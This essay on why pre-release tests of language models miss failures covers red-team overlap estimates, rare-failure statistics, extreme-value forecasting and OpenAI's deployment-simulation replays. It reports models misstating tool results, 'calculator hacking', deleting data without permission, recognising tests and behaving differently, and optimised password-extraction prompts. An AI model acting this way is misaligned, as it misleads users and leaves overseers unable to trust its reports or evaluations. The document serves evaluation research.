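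estimated total = (first team's findings × second team's findings) ÷ shared findings

Here that is 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different problems, so about 42 remain.

The estimate is rough. It would be 133 with 9 shared problems instead of 12, and 80 with 15. Somebody also has to decide when two reports describe the same problem, which may be difficult. Anthropic's reviewers often disagreed even about whether an attack had succeeded.

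More seriously, the method assumes that a problem one team finds is no easier than any other for the second team to find. This assumption fails when the teams have similar backgrounds. Suppose there are 100 problems, but 50 of them appear only when relatives share a phone, and nobody on either team shares one. The teams find 40 and 30 of the other 50. If each team's finds are a random sample of those 50, they will have about 24 in common, and the formula gives a total of 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50. The teams have found 46 between them, so only 4 problems seem to remain, when in fact 54 do.

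The same thing happens in a milder form whenever the same problems are easy for both teams to find. Their findings overlap more, so the estimate falls and the developer feels safer than it should. Two in-house teams that find nearly the same things may have found almost everything, or they may think alike. Conversely, if a manager assigns one team medical questions and the other legal ones, their findings will overlap very little and the estimate will be much too high.

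A developer that wants a useful estimate should therefore choose two teams that are as different as possible and give them the same task. Even then, the result is only a count, and the 42 remaining problems could all be trivial or could include the worst one.

### What wider recruitment costs, and what it cannot buy

Supporters of wider recruitment can reply that a company able to train a leading model can easily afford to try it without waiting for proof. The universities in Rastogi and colleagues' project received an average of $120 to $150 per person, or between $63,000 and $79,000 for the 524 testers. At Mechanical Turk rates, Anthropic's 38,961 conversations would have cost about the same.

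But paying the testers is only part of the expense. IMDA calls human testing and annotation very resource-intensive. It found annotation the hardest part of its project, because it had to find people who knew each language and culture, train them and check their work. The African and Indian project needed faculty supervisors and weekly meetings with the researchers. It also paid for a counsellor in Punjab, whom roughly 39% of the students there used. Looking for disturbing pictures can be distressing, and a developer that recruits vulnerable people to do it takes on responsibility for them.

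A deeper objection is that a hired tester, wherever she comes from, lacks a real user's local knowledge, time and need.

Local knowledge is the easiest of these to hire, as the Nigerian students showed. Giving testers enough time is harder, because twelve weeks is long for a red team but much shorter than M-PESA's pilot, and testers also have a session to complete.

Red teams may be unable to hire people who need the answers. A mother whose baby has a fever keeps asking until she gets an answer she can use, and then she acts on it, while a tester playing her is finished once he has flagged a bad reply. Payment gives him a different motive, to produce whatever the organisers reward. In Singapore's first exercise, participants earned three points for a biased answer to a single prompt, one point if it took three prompts and nothing if it took more. The organisers had a good reason for these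 rules, because they wanted short examples for an automated test. But the rules left participants with no incentive to have the kind of long, patient conversation in which players got GPT-3 to do arithmetic.

The organisers also asked only for failures, so a participant who discovered that a model could read knitting charts would have earned no points. The exercises are therefore fairly good evidence that different people notice different harms, but they provide little evidence about whether different people would discover new abilities or harmless new uses.

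### An experiment that could settle it

A developer could test the claim by giving the same unreleased model to four teams, two made up of experienced red-teamers and two of constrained users, such as people who share a phone and buy data by the day. Each team would have the same number of people, paid hours and tools, and the same instructions in a language its members know well. The instructions would ask the teams to look for surprising abilities and uses as well as harms.

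With two teams of each kind, a developer can separate the effect of background from the effect of adding any extra team. Suppose every team finds 40 problems. If the two expert teams have 20 in common, but an expert team and a user team have only 8 in common, background matters a great deal. If both pairs have about 20 in common, the developer could have learned as much by hiring more experts.

The judges should not know which team reported what, and they should include people from the users' communities, since outsiders might dismiss something like the cat's eye. The developer should also repeat the experiment with a second set of instructions, because wording can affect results so much that the first set might happen to suit one kind of tester.

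Giving testers equal hours makes the comparison between them fair, but hired testers still don't need the model's help. A fifth group could address this by drawing members from the same communities as the user teams and giving them the same access to the model, but letting them use it as they pleased for months, as M-PESA's borrowers did. Researchers would study their conversations with permission, looking first at only as many hours of use as the paid teams had so that the comparison stayed fair. If this group still revealed many things that the paid users had missed, recruiting testers from the right places would not be enough, and the developer would need to observe people using the model for their own needs.

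## The view that tests are too small

Even the five groups in that experiment would send a model only a tiny fraction of the requests it gets after release. A rival explanation of what testers miss is that some failures are so rare that only mass use will reveal them, whoever the users are.

Software engineers have known about such failures for a long time. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes a classic study of faults in nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. No tester can wait that long, but if 10,000 customers run the same program, each such fault will cause a failure for one of them about twice a year.

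Language models receive billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), so small differences in reliability matter. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compares a model that is right 99.9% of the time with one that is right 99.999% of the time. In a million queries, the first makes about 1,000 mistakes and the second about 10. In a test of 500 questions, both would more likely than not get a perfect score.

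### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Suppose a request makes the model fail with probability *p*. It passes with probability 1 − *p*, and if the requests are independent, *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a million, a test of 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of showing the failure. A test of a million requests has a 63% chance, and a test of ten million is almost certain to show it. Even very large tests can miss rarer failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of one million. The formula gives a chance of about 10%.

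The same formula shows how little a clean result proves. Suppose that *n* tests produce no failures. To find out how high the failure rate could still be, look for the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 100,000 failures a day in a service that handles 100 million requests. Lowering the upper limit to 1 in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

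Drug companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that it also works for subgroups, such as people of a certain age. If a trial of 3,000 patients included only 30 people over eighty, none of whom had the side effect, the upper limit on its rate in that age group is about 10%. Similarly, a test of 3,000 requests that finds no failures provides very little information about Yoruba speakers if only 30 of the requests were in Yoruba.

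The rule also overstates how much a team learns from similar tests. Zhao points out that 2,000 related responses can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones. Suppose a team gets its 3,000 requests by wording 100 questions in 30 ways each. If the wording makes no difference to the model, the team has in effect run 100 tests, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.1%. Some of the paid testers in Anthropic's early exercise used templates in much the same way.

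### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Rare failures can also come from a single request, because a model may answer the same request differently each time. The elicitation probability is the chance that one response to a given request shows a particular behaviour.

Angell and colleagues measured how often these probabilities are low but not zero. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around refusals, to five fairly small models that developers had trained to refuse. They first collected one reply per request, choosing the model's most likely next word at each step. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests, and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3%. They then collected 10,000 replies per request, letting the models vary their replies. Llama-3.1-8B now gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, and Olmo-3-7B to 18%. The larger test also showed a difference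 between models that had looked equally safe, as Qwen2.5-7B had matched Llama's 1.6% in the small test but reached only 64% in the large one.

These figures depend on the accuracy of the program that judged the replies. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, those errors alone would produce at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of the requests. Its error rate must have been lower for Olmo, since it flagged replies to only 18% of the requests, but some of the rare "harmful" answers may still be errors.

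The experiment is good evidence for the view that tests are too small. The users and the questions stayed the same, and most of the failures appeared only when the researchers kept asking.

### Forecasting the worst query

No developer can send a model billions of test requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, proposed a way to estimate how a model would behave if it received that many. The method uses a small test to measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the bad behaviour. This can be measured even if none of the queries has produced that behaviour. The method then uses the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest probabilities in a much larger set of queries.

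The highest probability tends to rise as the set grows, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village. To predict how fast it rises, Jones and colleagues looked for a scale on which the increase follows a straight line. They converted each elicitation probability *p* into a score by taking logarithms twice:

score = −log(−log *p*)

The first logarithm spreads out very small probabilities. The second keeps a rising line from predicting a probability above 1, however far someone extends it.

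Let *S* be the share of queries that score above a given level. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century, gives reasons to expect that log *S* often falls roughly in a straight line at the highest scores:

log *S* = *a* × score + *b*

The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Now let *Q* be the score that one query in *n* exceeds, which is a reasonable forecast of the highest score among *n* queries. At that level *S* is 1/*n*, so

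log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*

−log *n* = *aQ* + *b*

*Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

Jones and colleagues print log *n* − *b* in the last line, which appears to be a sign error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the version above. Undoing the two logarithms turns *Q* back into a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)).

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.000001, and the worst of 1,000 has 0.0001. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22. The line through these two points has *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −19.52, which gives the forecasts in the last two rows.

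| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | about 0.002 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | about 0.017 |

The table is easy to check if the probabilities are written as powers of ten. Each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4, then to −2.67 and −1.78. The formula printed in the paper has a sign error and would give a probability of 0.99 for the worst of 100 queries, so the error presumably didn't affect the forecasts.

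Even the worst of the 100,000 queries would fail to get a harmful answer 98% of the time. But low probabilities add up. If people sent all 100,000 queries once each, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

where each *p* belongs to a different query. On the line in this example, that comes to about 10%.

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test rather than to two points. Ten is still a small number, so one unusually bad query can skew the whole forecast.

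### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, another model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these as a test and forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating replies.

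The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more because they can lead a developer to believe that a dangerous model is safe.

The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 50, averaged on a logarithmic scale. Larger tests reduced the error, from a factor of about 100 with the smallest to about 20 with the largest. A developer can use forecasts this rough to see which topics need more attention, but they are a weak basis for declaring a model safe.

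A single sentence also poorly represents all the ways a model could give the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues generated full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. In some cases, no test query produced the key word more than half the time, but a query in the larger set did. The method had predicted this in 75% of those cases.

They also tried the method on a model's choices. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about matters like resisting shutdown, using about 100,000 different sets of background instructions, such as those for a medical or sales assistant. The forecasts were off by only about 15% on average. The simpler method did well too, with an average error of about 30%, so this was probably an easier task.

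All these models date from 2024, and Anthropic has replaced them several times since. The largest sets were also at most a thousand times the size of the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of queries, but nobody has checked, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion extends it by a factor of a million.

### Later tests of the method

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on eleven newer models that anyone can download, using prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They measured the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a test of 250 prompts gave a forecast about 60 times too low for another 2,050 prompts.

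Differences between users can't explain that example, because the researchers had divided a single pool of prompts at random. A small sample can easily miss a rare kind of prompt that is much more dangerous than the rest, which may be part of the explanation. The highest scores may also follow a curve instead of a straight line. Either way, the result supports the complaint that tests are too small but casts doubt on extrapolation as a remedy.

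Schwarzer and Niekum designed another experiment to show how a rare kind of prompt can make a forecast fail. They told a model to keep a password secret, then attacked it with ordinary tricks and with prompts that a program had optimised to extract the password. The optimised prompts made up 0.32% of the total. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one, so the forecast missed the worst attacks. They then trained the model so that its highest scores would lie closer to the line, which cut the squared error about sixtyfold. However, the training used the same kinds of attack that the model later faced, so a developer would have to know about a kind of attack before preparing for it.

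Other researchers have worked on measuring the probabilities with less computation. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal calculations to make it less safe, counted its harmful replies, and corrected for how much more likely the altered model was to write each one. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another method and suggests that its estimates could make the forecasts of Jones and colleagues more precise.

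Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to accurately forecast the worst query in a larger set. But their data consisted of 309 questions, each worded in 25 ways, and they split the wordings into two halves at random. Nearly every question must have appeared in both halves, which made the task easier than predicting the effect of new questions.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked for replies of at least 20,000 tokens, which waste computing power, and approached this rare behaviour in stages instead of extending a line. They generated 1,000 prompts, kept the tenth that produced the most extreme replies, generated variations on those, and repeated the process. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, they kept one tenth three times,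 and about a third of the final set reached the target. The probability was therefore about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries. The same number of random queries would, on average, have produced the behaviour only about once.

These prompts were strings of 40 tokens that a program had picked with random numbers. Real users don't write like that, so Eshra and colleagues say that their figures don't estimate how often the behaviour happens in use. Changing the model that supplied the tokens changed the estimate for the same tested model by up to a factor of a hundred. A model's failure rate therefore depends on who is asking and what they ask.

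### What a larger test cannot show

Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source. They also warn that attackers may adapt to a model and that people may start using it in new settings. OpenAI has measured changes in real traffic over time.

To see what happens when the assumption fails, divide users into groups. Let *w* be a group's share of all requests and *f* the failure rate for that group's requests. Then

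overall failure rate = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*f*ₖ

Zhao uses a similar calculation to argue that reliability depends on the user. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If nine-tenths of someone's questions resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, the model will get about 87% of them right. For someone with the opposite mixture, it will get about 59% right, so the two could disagree about how reliable the model is.

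A test has its own weights, which may differ from those of real use. Suppose 99% of requests come from people whose requests fail once in 100,000 times, and 1% come from people who share a phone, whose requests fail once in 50. The overall rate is

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00021

or about 1 in 4,800. If no tester shares a phone, the second group has a weight of zero in the test. The test will then point to a rate of 1 in 100,000, about 20 times too low. Running it for longer will make the wrong answer more precise.

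This is a problem for the idea that programs should generate test requests in bulk. For each topic, the 100,000 queries in Jones and colleagues' main experiment came from one model working from one set of instructions, so they had, in effect, a single author.

A larger test helps if it is a random sample of real requests, because every group then has some chance of appearing. But a group that supplies 1 in 1,000 requests has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of being absent from a test of 1,000 requests. Even if the group appears, it will probably supply only one or two requests, and the model may handle those well.

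Suppose the model fails on 10% of this group's requests. Failures from the group then make up 1 in 10,000 of all requests, and a random sample needs about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of containing one such failure. If the tester samples only from the group, about 30 requests are enough. Recruiting people from the group can therefore replace a thousandfold increase in test size.

Testers can deliberately include a group only if somebody knows that the group exists. A large enough random sample will include people whom no developer has thought of, which is the best argument for large tests. This argument applies only to requests from real people, because a program that writes requests from a developer's instructions is unlikely to represent groups the developer hasn't thought of.

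### Telling the two gaps apart

The scale gap and the population gap are harder to separate in practice than in the formula. Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful questions in ways not meant to trick anyone. For one question about spreading hatred of foreigners, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million. The most effective of 25 rewordings raised that estimate to 28%.

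Two people who want to know the same thing can therefore face very different risks. Someone who squeezes a question into 160 characters, or relies on translation software, may regularly use wordings that testers never try. A developer investigating a failure should resend the user's exact words, because a tidier version might almost never fail, and the developer could then wrongly attribute the original failure to bad luck.

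A developer could also vary the size and source of a test separately. It would first run a test of 1,000 requests, then one of 100,000 from the same source. If the larger test finds the failures that users later report, the first test was too small. The developer would then run another test of 1,000 requests, this time from different people. If the failures appear in that test, the problem was the source. Suppose users report 20 kinds of failure, and the original test found 2 of them, the larger test 5, and the test with different people 15. The population gap would then explain most of what the original test missed.

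Failures after release give another clue. If rare failures are equally likely for everyone's requests, a group that sends 1% of the requests should have about 1% of the failures. If 60 of 200 failures come from that group, instead of the expected 2, its requests must differ in some way that makes failure more likely. The developer has to look for the failures itself rather than rely on complaints, because some people complain more readily than others.

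The forecasting method could help here too, but only with a control. If real queries turn out worse than forecast, the users may be different, or the forecast itself may have been wrong, as it was with the WildChat prompts. To tell which, the developer should also forecast results for test queries set aside for this purpose. If the forecast is accurate for those queries but not for real ones, different users are the more likely explanation.

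Case histories are a poor guide to which gap is more common. Missed calls and step-by-step sums became famous because they worked for other people who tried them. When a model does something once in a million requests, the user who saw it can't easily show anyone else, because the same words will probably get an ordinary answer the next time. Case histories will therefore tend to be about the population gap, even if the scale gap causes just as many failures.

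## The view that past users can stand in for future ones

A large random sample of real conversations would avoid that bias, because it would include both failures that nobody could repeat and tricks that everybody heard about. A model with no users yet has no such sample, but its developer usually has plenty of conversations with the previous model. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for testing a new model on those conversations, called deployment simulation. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes it as a preview of how a model may behave in use.

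The method works only if people ask a new model for much the same things they asked of the old one. A developer can check this fairly directly by recording its forecasts and comparing them with real use after release.

### How a replay works

Williams and colleagues, who developed the method at OpenAI, describe five steps.

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the model's reply.
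2. Have the unreleased model write a new reply.
3. Run an automated search through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Write fixed grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and have another model count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results.

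Suppose a man asked the old model about trains to his sister's town, got an answer, and then asked whether he could take his bicycle. A replay of the conversation might stop after the second question. The new model receives both questions and the old model's answer about trains, then writes its own reply about the bicycle, which the man never sees.

No tester had to think of asking about bicycles, and a developer can widen the test by replaying more conversations instead of inventing more questions. The developer still has to notice what is wrong with the replies, and a million replies are too many for people to read, so a lot depends on the automated search.

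### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. They used conversations with each of the first three models to forecast how the next would behave. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

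They compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's existing tests, a set of difficult requests that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered only disallowed content. When the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the existing test in 7 (54%).

Three of the existing test's six misses involved extremist content. Every model had a perfect score on those requests, so the test could not show a change in either direction. Without these three cases, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and the existing test 7 out of 10. The simulation avoids the weakness of a test that every model passes, but 13 cases are too few to say how large its advantage is.

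The simulation did less well against a much simpler method, which was to assume that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, hardly better than a coin toss. Williams and colleagues also scored each forecast by how probable it made the actual results. If the forecast rate is *p* and the misbehaviour occurs in *K* of *N* replies, the score is

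−(*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)) ÷ *N*

and lower is better. On average the simulation scored slightly worse than the assumption of no change, though the difference could easily be chance.

The simulation did predict rates better than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI emphasises these categories because large changes matter most, but selecting them favours the simulation, because the assumption of no change is off by at least that factor in every one. A developer also can't tell before release which categories will change this much.

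These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
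| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the method's best result, shown in the top row, misstated tool results became three times as common, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. Across all three models, half the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate, according to OpenAI.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts in the table were not made entirely in advance. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. Later they corrected two errors in the figures for the simpler methods, and both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison. The corrections are a good reason to trust their account, which outsiders can't check because the conversations are private.

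### Calculator hacking

The last row of the table concerns calculator hacking, OpenAI's name for a habit GPT-5.1 had picked up. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues found that their automated search would have caught this before release if they had replayed GPT-5's conversations with GPT-5.1 at the time.

This is encouraging because ordinary requests from old conversations can reveal a new model's misbehaviour even if the old conversations contain no examples of it. But the researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they ran the search, and it was fairly common. It was also the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT during the period, so the search has been shown to work in only one case.

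The simulation badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would do it. It predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In a service that answers 100 million messages a day, that would mean 35,200 cases a day instead of the predicted 1,700. A developer who trusted the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved when it was getting worse.

OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. The company has improved the simulation, but after the earlier miss, this result is only moderately reassuring. The company also says it could not fairly check its forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. The improvements were probably worth making, but they left that release without the check that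 makes the method trustworthy.

### The rarest behaviour it can detect

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Something just below that limit could still happen almost 500 times a day in a service with 100 million daily messages.

Misbehaviour has to be more common to be discovered than to be measured once it is known. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. A behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 replies would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The search found nothing new, so they concluded that GPT-5.4 had no new misbehaviour more common than once in 35,000 replies. That conclusion depends on their assumption, and the search could overlook ten odd replies among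 700,000 if each looked harmless by itself.

For rarer failures, a developer needs red teams, or methods such as forecasting from extreme values.

### Why a replay looks less like a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and OpenAI says this has already affected the results of some behavioural tests. Real conversations contain fewer clues that a model is being tested. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from real use or from tests, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of those in each group of conventional tests.

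Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

The model's private reasoning showed a similar pattern. It mentioned a test of its behaviour in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replays and 26.8% of conversations in a set of tests for scheming. A reply in an online discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues suggests why the rate was lower in replays than in real use. Tool errors and unexpected file changes can make a model suspect a test, and the replays may have contained fewer of them.

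This advantage has become more important. Transformer, a news site about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning referred to tests much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Apollo Research, an independent organisation with early access to Astra, concluded that the model's low rate of misbehaviour in its tests was therefore not substantial evidence either way. Replayed conversations might give better evidence, but the figures of about 5% are for GPT-5.2, and a newer model may detect differences that GPT-5.2 did not.

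Newer models also make the grading harder. The program that counts dishonest replies reads the model's reasoning, and OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model's reasoning stopped showing when its replies were dishonest, the grader would miss those replies both before and after release. The forecast would then match the measured rate, but both would be too low.

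### What the errors say about users

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from ChatGPT or because people's conversations have changed. Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the requests were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates came from the simulation or from chance. They then measured the effect of using old conversations by comparing these replays with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations.

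Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replays and the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since dealt with that difference.

This result is evidence against a large population gap among ChatGPT's existing users. If those users had asked GPT-5.4 for very different things, the old conversations would have been a poor guide to how often it misbehaved, even in a perfect simulation. The result is stronger than it appears because the old conversations also contained GPT-5.2's earlier replies, which could have influenced what GPT-5.4 wrote next.

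But the two sets of users were bound to be similar. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January 2026 and the GPT-5.4 ones began on 12 March, so many people were presumably in both sets. The product was the same, and the new model was a modest improvement on the old one. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would work if a model's abilities jumped suddenly.

An accurate overall forecast can also hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose a misbehaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies to existing users. A price cut then attracts people who share phones. They send 1% of all messages, and the misbehaviour occurs in 100 of every 100,000 replies to them. The overall rate becomes

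0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.9

A forecast of 10 would be only about 8% too low, which is excellent for this method, even though the new users face ten times the risk. OpenAI could look for such differences by forecasting separately for each language or type of phone, but Williams and colleagues published only overall rates.

### Whose conversations are missing

The sample came only from people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excluded OpenAI's employees, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all use of the business service ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex and the API.

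Some of these exclusions had good privacy reasons and others had technical ones, but together they remove many of the people most likely to surprise a developer. Someone planning a fraud has an obvious reason to opt out or use a temporary chat. A knitter who attaches a photograph of her crooked sleeve is also missing, because the GPT-5.6 simulation also excluded conversations that combined text with other media.

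Leaving out the API matters most for users with few resources. The teachers in Sierra Leone reached OpenAI's model through a WhatsApp chatbot, and AI Dungeon's players reached GPT-3 through a game. A sample of ChatGPT conversations, however large, includes nobody who uses AI only through products like these.

The study also covered only the Thinking models. If people on the free version use them less than subscribers do, the sample contains too few people with little money.

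### One reply at a time

Each replay ends after one new reply, so it can't show what the user would have done next. The user may ask for something more ambitious after a surprisingly good answer, or rephrase the request after a refusal.

Suppose OpenAI had tested GPT-3 before its release by replaying AI Dungeon stories that players wrote with GPT-2. The stories would have been better, but probably very few would have included arithmetic problems, because GPT-2 gave players little reason to ask for any. If a problem had appeared, the replay would have ended after GPT-3's first answer, before the player could persuade a character to work through it step by step.

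Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns of conversation and found that it didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. This is reassuring about the rates of common misbehaviour, but a developer can't learn from it whether people would discover a new use over a long conversation, because a simulated user would have to discover it first.

A replay also treats every conversation separately, whereas people learn from one another. If one person finds a trick in January and describes it online in March, thousands may be using it by April. A sample from January would contain the trick once at most, and anyone forecasting from that sample would be assuming that the trick stays that rare.

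Replays could still reveal some new abilities, because people often ask a model for things it can't do. If last year's users pasted in knitting charts and got nonsense, a replay might show that the new model reads them correctly. OpenAI's automated search looked only for misbehaviour, but the company notes that the method could measure any property of a model's replies. Replays would miss abilities that nobody thought to ask for, or that people had stopped asking for because the old model always failed.

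### Replaying work that changes things

Replays are harder when a model acts as well as writes. A coding agent may read files, change them and send requests over a network hundreds of times in one task. Rebuilding everything as it was on the original day may be impossible, but running an untested model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's answer is to have a second model simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding tasks from the company's own employees. At first, another model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original record, a copy of the code from the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

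The method later gave a useful warning about GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated coding tasks, the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things a user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model. Those employees work for one company and know the product unusually well, so they are very different from users with few resources.

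### A public substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then compared the results with real use.

WildChat predicted model misbehavior better than its age would suggest. Forecasts based on it were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent conversations. They also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that WildChat also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at roughly the real rate.

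These results suggest that a test doesn't have to use exactly the right people. WildChat's users wrote to much older models, and far more of them asked about programming than in some other samples, but their requests gave a rough idea of how newer models would misbehave. Many kinds of misbehaviour probably depend more on the model than on the details of the request.

The substitute worked much less well for behaviour involving tools and long tasks. For six such categories, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the conversations they replayed had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. A model has little opportunity to lie about finishing a long task in conversations this short.

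Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

Anyone can put the same requests from a public collection to different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 requests from WildChat and 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two methods ranked those models in almost the same order. However, an OpenAI model judged the WildChat replies and may have favoured OpenAI's models. The researchers got nearly the same ranking with a second judge, but it was also an OpenAI model.

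### What donated conversations would add

WildChat's users could all find and use a research website, so the collection can't show how a model responds to people who use AI only through WhatsApp or text messages. A developer could fill part of this gap by asking users with few resources to donate conversations and replaying them with the unreleased model.

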